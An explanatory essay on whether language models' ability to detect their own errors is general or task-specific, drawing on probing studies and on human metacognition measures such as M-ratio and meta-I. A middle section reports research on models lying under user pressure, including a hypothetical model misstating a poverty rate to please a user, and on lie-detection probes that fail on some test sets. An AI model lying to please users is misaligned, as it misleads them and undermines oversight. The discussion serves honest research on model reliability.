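# Is a language model's knowledge of its own errors one skill or many?

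## What it means for a language model to know it is wrong

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its wrong answers usually read as fluently as its right ones, but information inside the model partly separates the two. A correctness signal is any such information that helps predict whether the model's own answer is right. Psychologists have studied the human counterpart, metacognition, for much longer. Metacognition is the monitoring and control of one's own thinking, and psychologists have long disagreed over whether it is one general capacity or a set of skills, each specific to a kind of task. Researchers now face the same question about language models. If the capacity is general, an error detector built on trivia questions might also work on arithmetic or legal advice. Otherwise, each kind of task may need its own detector.

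A language model "knows" it is wrong, in the sense used here, when some signal separates its right answers from its wrong ones better than chance. This implies nothing about whether the model is aware of its errors.

### One wrong answer and three places to look

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, so "Volvo Buses" is right and "Volvo" is acceptable. The model's most probable answer by far was "BMW", which makes an engine also called the B58. None of the 1,000 answers they drew from the model was "Volvo Buses".

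The error might show in the probabilities of the answer's tokens. A model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token, and the product of the probabilities of an answer's tokens measures how likely the model is to produce that answer. A low product could warn of an error, but for "BMW" it was 0.761.

One can also ask the model how confident it is, and it may answer in words or with a number. Another method is to show it a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and record the probability it assigns to replying yes. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) called this probability P(True) in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic that is the usual starting point for research on the subject. Gekhman and colleagues used P(True) because stated numbers did poorly in their early trials. P(True) for "BMW" was 0.941, so this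 measure also gave no warning.

The remaining place is the model's hidden states, the vectors of numbers that it computes on the way to each token. Gekhman and colleagues trained a small classifier, a probe, to read correctness from them. Here are the scores for six candidate answers:

| Candidate answer | Right? | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
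| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

Only the probe ranks both correct answers highest. This example is hand-picked, and Gemma is the favourable case for the probe. Over roughly 1,700 questions per model, the probe ranked answers better than any method based on the model's output probabilities, but its average relative advantage was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama 3 8B.

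### Hidden states, probes and AUROC

A model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces one vector per token, called a hidden state. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, has 32 layers, and each of its hidden states contains 4,096 numbers.

A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers and training has set their weights to 2 and −1. An answer with the hidden state (1.0, 0.4) gets 2 × 1.0 − 1 × 0.4 = 1.6, and an answer with (0.5, 1.5) gets −0.5. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−z), then converts each sum z to a score between 0 and 1, in this case 0.83 and 0.38. Training adjusts the weights until right answers tend to score high and wrong ones low.

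A probe's weights form a vector, which defines a direction in the space of hidden states. The further an answer's hidden state lies along that direction, the higher the score. Researchers can therefore compare two probes without running either on new data, by taking the cosine of the angle between their directions. The cosine is 1 when the directions coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, so unrelated probes would have a cosine near 0.

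Researchers mostly grade a detector by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that it scores a random positive case, here a right answer, above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. We can do a small version of this calculation with the table, where two right answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs. The probe orders all eight correctly. P(True) orders five correctly and ties on one, since "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" both score 0.980. The probability of writing the answer orders three correctly. A full AUROC pools the answers to many different questions, which can change the result, because a score that orders the candidates for one question well may not be comparable across questions.

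How well a probe detects errors depends a good deal on which token it reads. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, let models answer in full sentences and found the signal strongest at the tokens that carry the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. With Mistral 7B Instruct on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, a probe at the last token of the response reached an AUROC of 0.71, and one at the answer tokens reached 0.85. The best method based on token probabilities reached 0.75, and P(True) reached 0.74. The gap was far wider on WinoBias, which tests whether a model resolves pronouns without relying on gender stereotypes about jobs. There the probe reached 0.92, compared with at most 0.59 for the token probabilities and 0.45 for P(True), slightly worse than guessing. The comparison somewhat favours the probe, because it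 was trained on labelled answers to the same kind of question and the other methods had no such training.

The ranking of the other two measures is not fixed either. In Gekhman and colleagues' study, P(True) beat token probabilities in every setting. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, compared token probabilities with the confidence that four models stated in words on multiple-choice questions. There, token probabilities did better, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80 against 0.53 to 0.65 for stated confidence. Stated confidence was better at predicting whether the model would later stand by its answer or withdraw it. Part of the disagreement between the studies probably comes from the format, since a multiple-choice answer is a single letter, whereas the probability of a free-form answer is split among wordings such as "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses".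 Confidence written out as a number or phrase also may not carry the same information as P(True). "The model's confidence" is therefore not one quantity, and a result about one measure of it may not hold for another.

### Ranking answers against estimating their chances

AUROC measures discrimination, which is how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones. It does not measure calibration. Scores are calibrated if about 70% of answers scored 0.7 are right, about 20% of those scored 0.2 are right, and so on.

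Either can exist without the other. A model that is right on 60% of questions and attaches 0.6 to every answer is perfectly calibrated and discriminates not at all. The probe in the Volvo example ranks all eight pairs correctly, yet every one of its scores is below 0.5, so anyone who treated 0.5 as the dividing line would throw out both right answers. (One question cannot convict it of poor calibration, since an answer with a score of 0.465 ought to be wrong about half the time.)

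Kadavath and colleagues trained a 52-billion-parameter model to predict, from the question alone, the probability that it would answer correctly, which they called P(IK), for "I know". For each training question, they sampled 30 answers and used the share of correct ones as the target. A predictor trained only on TriviaQA ranked arithmetic problems very well, with an AUROC of 0.928. But its Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, was 0.194, not far below the 0.25 that a constant prediction of 0.5 would get. When the training included arithmetic, the AUROC rose only to 0.987, while the Brier score fell to 0.042.

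Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor discrimination. Given a sample of labelled answers from the task, one can rescale the scores to match the observed frequencies, and this leaves AUROC unchanged as long as the scores keep their order. Such rescaling cannot fix a signal that ranks answers badly, so the debate over one skill or many is mostly about discrimination. However, AUROC also varies with how good the model is at the task, and psychologists devised a measure called metacognitive efficiency to correct for that.

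### False statements, wrong answers and lies

Studies of "truthfulness" in language models often run together three properties that need separate tests.

One property is the truth of a statement that the model reads. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) fed models sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" and trained probes to tell true sentences from false ones. They explicitly distinguish this work from research on another property, the correctness of an answer that the model produces.

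Judging whether a statement is false is easy to confuse with judging whether one's own answer is wrong, because a model can read an answer it has written. In practice, a model's own errors are harder to detect because they are the ones it finds plausible. Kadavath and colleagues found that models of every size could more easily tell right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from smaller models. A probe that is very good at detecting false sentences about cities may therefore do much less well on the errors that matter to a user.

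The third property is whether the model asserts something it represents as false. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define a lie as a statement that differs from the model's belief and is intended to make someone accept it as true. They take a model's belief to be the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it to deceive. They define inaccuracy as a false belief.

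One of their test items concerns the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. Suppose a model answers 9% when asked repeatedly in neutral terms. If it puts 9% into a press statement, it has made an honest mistake, because the answer is wrong but matches what the model represents as true. If it writes 4% because the user wants a flattering figure, the answer is both wrong and a lie. If it writes 11.4% because the user wants a gloomy figure, it has lied even though the figure is correct. A perfect detector of wrong answers would flag the honest mistake and miss this last lie.

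The distinction also appears in measurements. Across 27 models available by early 2025, Ren and colleagues found that those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest under pressure (−0.60). Using a benchmark that scores only right answers to measure honesty would have made the larger models look more honest when they tended to be less so.

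In the Volvo example, nobody pressed Gemma to deceive, so if it also answers "BMW" consistently, the answer is an honest mistake by Ren and colleagues' definition. Yet a probe of the model's internal state ranked the right answer higher. The probe learned from human labels which patterns accompany right answers, so its success shows that the information is present in the model, but not that the model treats "BMW" as false or uses the information at all.

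Detecting lies with a probe is also difficult because, in ordinary training examples, the true answer is usually also the likely one and the one the instructions call for, so the probe may track any of these. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) found that truth probes can conflate the correct answer with the prescribed one, and that such probes did not consistently rank a model's actual lies in a game. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) built test sets in which the truth conflicts with the likely answer, a persona's belief, or compliance with an instruction. For Llama 3.3 70B, a probe of a well-known design scored an AUROC of 0.98 on one of these sets and 0.07 on another, where it ranked the false answer above the true one in 93% of pairs.

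### Four senses of "one skill"

Researchers who ask whether self-monitoring is one skill may mean any of four things, and each requires a different kind of experiment.

A language model's knowledge of its errors could be a single skill in the sense that one direction in its activations marks them all. One linear probe would then detect errors in trivia, arithmetic and code. To test this, researchers can train the probe on one task and measure its AUROC on another.

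One skill could mean a single internal process that produces the signal whatever the task. Probes can't establish this because they only read a model's internal states, so testing it requires intervening on the model. *SCIURus* (Teplica, Liu and colleagues, 2025) disabled or restored parts of eight models on questions that mostly call for factual recall, and found that the same interventions largely changed both the models' accuracy and the output of a P(IK) probe. So on recall tasks, confidence seems to come from the same parts of the model that produce the answer. This could be evidence against a single skill. If arithmetic uses different parts of the network from recall, and the signal always arises alongside the answer, then the signal would arise in different parts too.

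Psychologists usually call an ability one skill when performance on different tasks rises and falls together. If people who judge their own memory well also judge their own eyesight well, that suggests a common capacity. We can also ask whether models that judge their own errors well on one task do so on others. In their survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) found only early evidence on this, suggesting that models' metacognitive efficiency varies from one subject to another. They listed whether a single global mechanism exists as an open question.

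Finally, calling it one skill could mean that training on one task improves the others. Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK) predictor showed this only in part. After training on TriviaQA alone, it scored an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions but 0.687 on writing Python functions, 0.624 on school mathematics problems and 0.606 on predicting the last word of a passage. Training on four tasks together, not including these mathematics problems, raised the mathematics score to 0.752.

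What carried over may not even have been self-knowledge, because a predictor can do well by learning which questions are hard for everyone. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models with different training data on trivia questions that only one of them got right. Each model gave higher P(IK) scores to the questions that it alone could answer than to those that only the other could answer, so part of the signal was specific to the model. That part was small, about 6 percentage points (0.463 against 0.408 for one model, 0.477 against 0.409 for the other).

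A model can have one skill in one of these senses and several in another. It might have a single routine that measures how well the evidence supports an answer, but record the result along one direction for trivia and along a perpendicular one for arithmetic. A probe trained on trivia would then do no better than chance on arithmetic, yet damage to the routine would spoil the signal on both tasks. Alternatively, models might have two unrelated monitors, one for each task, that both improve as models get larger. The two abilities would then correlate strongly across model sizes, and someone who looked only at the correlation would conclude that there was a single monitor.

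Orgad and colleagues found that a probe trained to detect errors on one dataset rarely beat plain token probabilities on another, except where the two tasks drew on similar skills. An earlier result had suggested to them a general mechanism. In nearly all their datasets and models, the signal of whether an answer was correct was strong just after the question, weakened as the response went on, and was strongest at the answer tokens. This shared pattern is weak evidence for a shared process, because one would expect the answer tokens to carry information about the answer however many mechanisms produced it.

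## Measuring self-monitoring separately from task skill

To find out whether people or models that judge their own answers well on one task also do so on others, researchers need a self-monitoring score for each task. AUROC can serve as this score, but it also varies with skill at the task. It measures what psychologists call metacognitive sensitivity, which they distinguish from metacognitive bias, a tendency to report high or low confidence regardless of accuracy.

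### Why an easier task looks like better self-monitoring

Suppose someone has to say which of two circles contains more dots and then rate their confidence. On some trials the difference is too small to see, so they guess. *Measuring metacognitive performance* (Guggenmos, 2021) points out that even a perfect judge of their own answers cannot know which guesses are right. The more often people have to guess, the less their confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones.

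We can calculate the size of this effect for an ideal observer, whose confidence uses all the evidence behind each choice. Its AUROC is 0.66 when it is right on 69% of trials and 0.80 when it is right on 84%, even though its self-monitoring is perfect in both cases.

Suppose that 200 people do two tasks, and that those who are good at one tend to be good at the other, perhaps because they pay more attention. Their AUROCs on the two tasks will correlate even if they are all ideal observers. Someone who looked only at the AUROCs might conclude that self-monitoring is a general skill, when only skill at the tasks themselves is shared. The same problem arises in research on language models. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) warns that an easy task can make metacognition look high by accident.

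### From d' to M-ratio

Signal detection theory, a framework from the study of perception, can be used to correct for task performance. In the dots task, either the left or the right circle has more dots, and the observer receives noisy evidence about which. We can picture the evidence on each trial as a number. Over many trials, these numbers form two overlapping bell curves, one for "left" trials and one for "right" trials. The observer answers "right" whenever the number exceeds a cut-off, called the criterion. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is called d' (pronounced "d-prime"). It measures how well the observer can tell the two cases apart.

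To estimate d', call the answer "right" a hit when it is correct and a false alarm when it is not. Then

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve: z(0.5) is 0, and z(0.84) is about 0.99 because 84% of the curve lies below that point. With a hit rate of 0.84 and a false-alarm rate of 0.16, d' is 0.99 − (−0.99), or about 1.99.

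Unlike plain accuracy, d' separates an observer's sensitivity from their bias towards one answer. A second observer who leans towards answering "right" might have a hit rate of 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of 0.36. If the two kinds of trial are equally common, this observer is correct only 80% of the time, compared with 84% for the first, yet d' is again about 2. Both observers distinguish the two kinds of trial equally well, but the second has a lower criterion for answering "right".

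An ideal observer's confidence grows with the distance between the evidence and the criterion. Signal detection theory therefore predicts, for a given d' and criterion, how often an ideal observer will give each confidence rating after right and wrong answers. In 2012 Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau defined meta-d' as the d' that an ideal observer would need to produce the confidence ratings someone actually gave.

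Fitting meta-d' starts from a table of counts. In an example from *HMeta-d* (Fleming, 2017), a person sees one of the two stimuli 186 times. They identify it correctly 170 times, 100 of them with top confidence, and incorrectly 16 times, only one of them with top confidence. A program then searches for the value of meta-d' and the cut-offs between confidence levels that make the counts in the table most probable.

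Meta-d' and d' have the same units, so we can divide meta-d' by d' to get the M-ratio. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) calls what this ratio measures metacognitive efficiency. If the first observer above has a meta-d' of 1.4, their M-ratio is 1.4/1.99, or about 0.70. This observer is right 84% of the time, but their confidence is only as informative as that of an ideal observer who is right 76% of the time.

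An M-ratio of 1 means that confidence is as informative as the evidence behind the choices allows. A value below 1 suggests that the confidence rating lost some of that information. When Fleming simulated an observer with a d' of 2 and added noise to the confidence but not to the choice, the M-ratio fell to about 0.64. A value above 1 suggests that confidence used information that the choice did not, as when people notice a mistake just after pressing the key. Dayan (2023), in *Metacognitive Information Theory*, simulated an observer that received a second piece of evidence after choosing. The M-ratio was 1.7 when that evidence was weak and 4.5 when it was strong.

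Neither reading is certain. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, notes that the ratio can also differ from 1 for other reasons, such as cut-offs between confidence levels that drift from trial to trial, or a test that mixes easy and hard items.

### Estimating M-ratio from few trials

Meta-d' needs a lot of data because it depends on how confident people are in their wrong answers, and errors can be scarce. At 84% correct, 40 trials yield about six errors. Some combinations of answer and confidence level may never occur, and the standard methods then add a small artificial count to each combination, which can bias the result.

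Guggenmos analysed the Confidence Database, a public collection of experiments in which people rated their confidence, and found that M-ratio estimates were more erratic when people completed fewer trials. Among participants with at least 400 trials, 2.4% had a negative M-ratio and 4% had one above 1.5. In studies with fewer than 200 trials per person, the shares were 4% and 10%.

Fleming's remedy is to estimate everyone together with a hierarchical Bayesian model. The model assumes that people's M-ratios (strictly, their logarithms) come from a common bell curve, and it estimates each person's value and the curve's centre and width together. The less data a person has, the more their estimate is pulled towards the group. The model also gives a range of plausible values for each quantity, so uncertain estimates count for less than precise ones.

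Fleming tested this on simulated groups of 20 people with known M-ratios. With fewer than about 200 trials per person, the standard methods too often indicated that a group's M-ratio differed from its true value. The hierarchical model mostly avoided this error with as few as about 50 trials. To compare tasks, researchers can estimate the correlation between M-ratios within the model, so that the estimate reflects the uncertainty about each person's M-ratio. Mazancieux, Fleming and colleagues (2020) used this approach in *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* because they had only 40 trials per task from each of 181 participants.

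Running an ordinary statistical test on the model's individual estimates would be a mistake. The model uses everyone's data to estimate each person's value, so the estimates are not independent.

### How noise hides a real correlation

Poor task control can create a correlation that isn't there, and noise does the opposite. The reliability of a score is the share of its variation that reflects lasting differences between people. If two scores are unreliable, their correlation shrinks:

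observed r = true r × √(reliability of score 1 × reliability of score 2).

If the true correlation is 0.5 and both scores have a reliability of 0.3, the observed correlation will be about 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.15. A study needs about 30 people for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5, but about 350 to detect one of 0.15.

A reliability of 0.3 is realistic. Rahnev compared the M-ratios of 70 people across six days of a task in which they judged whether a display held more X's or more O's. The last two columns of this table apply the formula to his figures:

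| Trials per person | Reliability of M-ratio between days | How a true correlation of 0.5 would appear | People needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.16 | 0.08 | about 1,200 |
| 100 | 0.23 | 0.12 | about 590 |
| 200 | 0.29 | 0.15 | about 370 |
| 400 | 0.42 | 0.21 | about 180 |

These figures come from a single experiment and may understate how reliable the scores are in some studies. Scores were much more consistent within a day. With 100 trials, scores from odd-numbered and even-numbered trials correlated above 0.8. Much of the instability therefore seems to come from differences between days, and it might be smaller when two tasks are done in one session. A hierarchical model can compensate for having few trials, but it cannot separate a lasting trait from unusually good performance on one day.

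Raw measures looked more stable. The simplest, average confidence when right minus average confidence when wrong, had a reliability of 0.75 with 400 trials. However, d', which measures task skill, had a reliability of 0.84, so the raw measures may owe their stability to the task skill that researchers want to remove. This makes it hard to show that self-monitoring is a set of separate skills, because the measure that better removes task skill is noisier, and finding no correlation in a study of 30 or 50 people is weak evidence that none exists.

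### How far to trust M-ratio

Rahnev ran the same tests on 17 measures of metacognition, using six large datasets from the Confidence Database. Raw measures rose steeply as the task got easier. The AUROC of confidence, for example, averaged 2.29 standard deviations higher in the easiest condition than in the hardest. M-ratio, which divides meta-d' by d', fell by 0.18, a slight overcorrection for task difficulty. Subtracting d' from meta-d' overcorrected more, by 0.58.

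M-ratio also rose by 0.27 standard deviations when Rahnev recoded people's ratings towards higher confidence. If people who are generally confident on one task are also confident on another, this bias could slightly raise both of their M-ratios and make the two correlate, even if the skills are separate.

Very hard tasks cause a different problem, because a small d' magnifies the effect of errors in meta-d' on the ratio of meta-d' to d'. With a d' of 2, an error of 0.2 in meta-d' shifts the ratio by 0.1, but with a d' of 0.2 the same error shifts it by 1. Rahnev therefore advises researchers to aim for a d' above 1, or about 69% correct, and to collect at least 400 trials per person when they study differences between people.

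Guggenmos was more critical after analyzing the wider database, which covers 6,912 people. He concluded that no current measure is independent of task performance. M-ratio fell by about 0.08 for each extra unit of d', and the hierarchical version, which has advantages when there are few trials, fell by 0.19.

Rausch and Hellmann, in *Why we no longer trust in default measures of metacognitive efficiency*, make the more basic objection that M-ratio controls for performance and criterion placement only if confidence arises in one specific way, and nobody knows that it does. Rahnev accepts many of the criticisms but found no measure that clearly did better overall, so he still recommends M-ratio as the default, alongside at least one other measure. That seems reasonable for simple two-choice tasks but helps less elsewhere. Ershadmanesh, Gholamzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognitive efficiency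 in learned value-based choice*, point out that it is hard to correct for performance in the same way when people learn the values of their options as they go.

### Measuring information instead

Dayan proposed a measure, meta-I, that doesn't use the bell curves. It is the mutual information between confidence and correctness, or how much knowing someone's confidence reduces our uncertainty about whether they are right.

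One of his examples is a person who judged the tilt of a striped patch 998 times and was right 855 times. Before we look at confidence, our uncertainty about any one answer is 0.593 bits (it would be 1 bit if right and wrong were equally likely, and 0 if every answer were right). Dayan then split the answers by confidence:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
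| High | 420 | 415 | 0.093 bits |
| Low | 578 | 440 | 0.793 bits |

The average remaining uncertainty, weighted by the number of answers, is 0.499 bits. Confidence has therefore removed 0.094 bits, and this is meta-I.

Like AUROC, meta-I depends on task performance. Dayan gives two ways to normalise it. The first divides it by the meta-I of an ideal observer with the same d', which closely parallels M-ratio. The second divides it by the initial uncertainty, which gives 0.094/0.593, or 16%, for the person above. The second doesn't use d', so it works for any task whose answers are right or wrong.

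By Dayan's figures, an ideal observer with a d' of 1 removes about 6% of the uncertainty about whether its answers are correct, while one with a d' of 2 removes about 19%. Dividing by the initial uncertainty therefore does not separate self-monitoring from task skill in the way M-ratio tries to.

Meta-I also goes up when people can make good use of more confidence levels, which Dayan considers a virtue, and it changes with where the analyst draws the lines between levels. With little data, it comes out too high because chance patterns look like information. The usual correction is to shuffle the confidence ratings among the answers many times and measure how much apparent information remains. Finally, meta-I ignores what the ratings mean, so someone who was always sure when wrong and unsure when right would get a perfect score.

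Researchers have begun to use meta-I on language models. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) applied the version that divides by the initial uncertainty to four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using the average log-probability of an answer's tokens as its confidence. This measure ranked the four models in the same order as plain AUROC on both question sets. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) used a similar version in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* and acknowledged that it is not fully independent of accuracy. It is still unclear whether information measures work better than M-ratio in practice. Knecht, Franz and Meyen try to answer this in *Comparing M-Ratio to Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition* by running both through Rahnev's tests.

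### When the subject is a language model

Psychologists can recruit hundreds of people but get few trials from each, whereas researchers studying language models have few models but can run many trials on each. In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) gave three models at least 10,000 trials on each of three two-choice tasks, enough for M-ratio to work well. In one task, the models had to say whether someone had deleted a "the" from a sentence. GPT-5's d' was 126% larger than DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's, but the difference between their M-ratios was too uncertain to show that it mattered in practice. So GPT-5 was far better at the task, but not clearly better at judging its own answers after accounting for task performance.

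Running thousands of trials on each model does not make up for testing only a few models. If a study ranks four models on two unrelated abilities, the rank correlation, positive or negative, will be at least 0.8 in size a third of the time by chance. Models are also less independent of one another than people are. For example, two of Cacioli's four models are versions of Llama 3 8B.

Unlike a person, a model can answer the same question many times with no memory of its earlier attempts. Steyvers and colleagues used this to train models to state their confidence. They sampled several answers to each question, measured the share that agreed with the most common one, and converted that share into the accuracy that usually went with it. But another answer to the same question adds little to what we know about the model's confidence on other questions. Cacioli's 224,000 trials, for example, cover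 only 8,000 questions, each answered by four models at seven temperatures (settings that control how randomly the model picks tokens).

Benchmark questions usually vary in difficulty far more than the items in a perception experiment. A model might answer 95% of easy questions and 55% of hard ones correctly, with equal numbers of each. If it reports high confidence on every easy question and low confidence on every hard one, its AUROC is 0.77, even though its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones within either group. As with P(IK), a high score on a mixed benchmark may partly reflect the model's ability to recognize hard questions.

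Free-form answers raise a more basic difficulty, because d' requires two alternatives. When a model names the capital of Connecticut, there is one right answer and any number of wrong ones, so there are no hits and false alarms to count. Servajean and Servajean suggest relabelling such answers as correct or incorrect to fit the framework. Cacioli did something similar in an earlier version of his paper and then abandoned it. If "correct" and "incorrect" are treated as the two stimuli, d' and meta-d' both come from the same table of correctness against confidence, so M-ratio stays near 1 however good the model's self-monitoring is. The remaining differences between the models he tested mostly reflected whether confidence varied more among right answers or among wrong ones. Cacioli's objection looks right, since M-ratio compares two sources of information and this table provides only one.

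Researchers can therefore use only two-choice questions, where M-ratio applies, or study free-form answers with AUROC or meta-I and accept that the score partly reflects task skill. With free-form answers, they can reduce the influence of task skill by comparing models or tasks of similar accuracy.

Researchers also have to decide which free-form answers are right, and mistakes there can change the findings. Cacioli first graded answers with a program that looked for an exact or near match to an accepted answer. When he checked it against 1,200 human judgments, he found that it had marked 53% of one model's correct answers wrong and 26% of another's, mainly because they were inside longer sentences. After he fixed this, Mistral 7B's measured accuracy on trivia rose from 43% to 56%, and its normalised meta-I fell from 0.328, the highest of the four models, to 0.206, the third highest. With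 the original grades, ranking the models by accuracy gave exactly the reverse of ranking them by how informative their confidence was. With the corrected grades, the correlation between the two rankings was −0.80 on trivia and zero on the second set of questions.

The faulty grades probably inflated Mistral's score because the program was partly grading answers on their length. If a model's longer answers also have different average token probabilities, its confidence will help predict which answers the program rejects, and this looks just like self-monitoring. The improved program also makes errors. In a further check, 18% of the answers it rejected were correct, and this share still differed between models by a factor of 2.4.

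## Do people who judge themselves well on one task do so on others?

Grading answers is less of a problem in experiments on people, because psychologists mostly use two-choice tasks in which one option is clearly right. M-ratio, which measures self-monitoring relative to task skill, suits such tasks, and researchers have compared people's M-ratios across tasks for more than a decade. Most of the debate is about whether people use one general ability to monitor both perception and memory. If they do, people with a high M-ratio on perception tasks should tend to have a high one on memory tasks.

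### Perception and memory

Two studies published in 2013 reached different conclusions. Both used striped patches for the visual task and words for the memory task. McCurdy and colleagues tested 34 people and found a correlation of 0.47 between M-ratios on the two tasks, though they thought outliers had probably inflated it. Baird and colleagues tested 52 people and found no correlation.

Chance alone could explain why the studies disagree. If the true correlation between how well people judge themselves on different tasks is 0.3, a study of 34 people has about a 41% chance of detecting it, and a study of 52 people has about a 58% chance. One of two such studies would therefore detect the correlation and the other miss it about half the time.

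Lee, Ruby and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-Domain Association in Metacognitive Efficiency Depends on First-Order Task Types*, examined another difference between the studies. McCurdy and colleagues always showed two stimuli and asked people to choose between them, for example by picking the word they had seen before. Baird and colleagues did the same in their visual task, but in their memory task they showed a single word and asked whether people had seen it before.

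To test whether this mattered, Lee and colleagues ran three online experiments with 100 people each. Every task used clusters of circles. In the visual task, people judged the average size of the circles. In the memory task, they studied four patterns and then tried to recognise them. Each person did 120 trials of each task, and the program adjusted the difficulty to keep them right about 75% of the time.

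| Visual task | Memory task | People analysed | Correlation of M-ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two | Choose between two | 96 | 0.31 |
| Choose between two | Judge one | 93 | 0.07 |
| Judge one | Judge one | 94 | 0.09 |

Lee and colleagues traced the low correlations to "no" answers in the memory task. People who recognise a pattern can judge how familiar it looks, but people who answer "no" can rely only on a lack of familiarity. In the second experiment, meta-d' in the memory task was 1.51 after "yes" answers and 0.99 after "no" answers.

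This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The correlations of 0.31 and 0.07 differ significantly only on a one-tailed test (p = 0.039), which requires predicting which will be larger. The same test on 0.31 and 0.09 gives a p of about 0.07. In a study that seems to contradict the explanation, Morales and colleagues (2018) let people choose between two stimuli in both tasks and still found no correlation. However, they tested only 24 people, and Lee and colleagues calculated that a study of that size had a 22% chance of detecting an effect like their own.

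Also in 2018, Rouault and colleagues combined 19 experiments in a meta-analysis. The average correlation in self-monitoring was 0.55 between different perceptual tasks, including some that used different senses, and 0.09 between perception and memory (95% interval −0.02 to 0.21). Noise could have greatly lowered the second figure, because a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.09 if both scores had a reliability of 0.3. But perceptual scores that unreliable could not have correlated at 0.55. Self-monitoring therefore seems more consistent within perception than between perception and memory, although some of the studies used AUROC, and skill shared across tasks can raise correlations between AUROC scores.

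Shared skill at the tasks themselves is unlikely to explain every correlation in how well people judge their own performance. Song, Kanai and colleagues (2011), in *Relating inter-individual differences in metacognitive performance on different perceptual tasks*, found that people's metacognitive ability correlated strongly between judgements of two unrelated visual properties, but their skill at the two tasks did not. *Computational characterization of metacognitive ability in subjective decision-making* found a similar pattern in choices with no right answer, using one task about smaller rewards now or larger rewards later and another about lotteries. A model-based measure of metacognitive ability correlated at 0.58 between the two tasks, although how often people took the immediate reward was largely unrelated to how often they took the lottery.

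However, people who judge themselves well on one task do not always do so on a similar one. *Are the Contributions of Processing Experience and Prior Beliefs to Confidence Ratings* (Hu, Yang and Luo, 2022) describes a 2017 study by Samaha and Postle in which M-ratios correlated between seeing a stimulus's orientation and briefly remembering it, but not between judging orientation and judging contrast. The feature being judged seems to have mattered more than whether the task tested perception or memory.

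### Four tasks and 181 people

Mazancieux and colleagues tried to remove the main weaknesses of the earlier work. They tested 181 young adults at a French university, used more than two tasks, and always had people choose between two answers. Each task had 40 trials:

- **Word pairs:** people studied 40 pairs of unrelated words, then saw one word from each pair and chose its partner from two options.
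- **General knowledge:** they answered questions such as which painter best represents Cubism.
- **Dots:** they saw two circles for 0.7 seconds and chose the one with more dots.
- **Letters and numbers:** they saw a string such as 7A5N2 for one second, then chose the answer that gave the sum of the numbers followed by the letters, in this case 14AN.

After every answer, people rated their confidence from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. Mazancieux and colleagues estimated the correlations between M-ratios with a hierarchical model, which allows for the uncertainty in each person's score. For comparison, they also calculated each person's M-ratio separately and correlated the results.

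| Pair of tasks | M-ratio, hierarchical model (95% interval) | M-ratio, separate fits | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dots, general knowledge | 0.69 (0.36 to 0.94) | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Dots, letters and numbers | 0.65 (0.35 to 0.89) | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Word pairs, letters and numbers | 0.44 (0.24 to 0.63) | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Word pairs, general knowledge | 0.41 (0.14 to 0.66) | 0.05 | 0.34 |
| General knowledge, letters and numbers | 0.41 (0.16 to 0.65) | 0.12 | 0.37 |
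| Word pairs, dots | 0.28 (−0.03 to 0.60) | 0.10 | 0.19 |

In the hierarchical model, five of the six intervals exclude zero. The exception is the interval for word pairs and dots, the pair of tasks closest to the old dispute about memory and perception, though the estimate is close to the 0.31 that Lee and colleagues found. Shared task skill cannot easily explain the results. People's d' on the dots task was unrelated to their d' on general knowledge (a correlation of −0.08), yet their M-ratios on these two tasks were more highly correlated than those of any other pair.

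The separate fits give much weaker correlations, and only the top two in the table remain significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The hierarchical estimates are two to eight times as large as the separate ones, which would be the right adjustment if the separate scores had reliabilities of roughly 0.1 to 0.4. Reliabilities that low are believable with 40 trials. For example, people got about 90% of the letters-and-numbers trials right, so a typical person's M-ratio on that task was based on about four errors.

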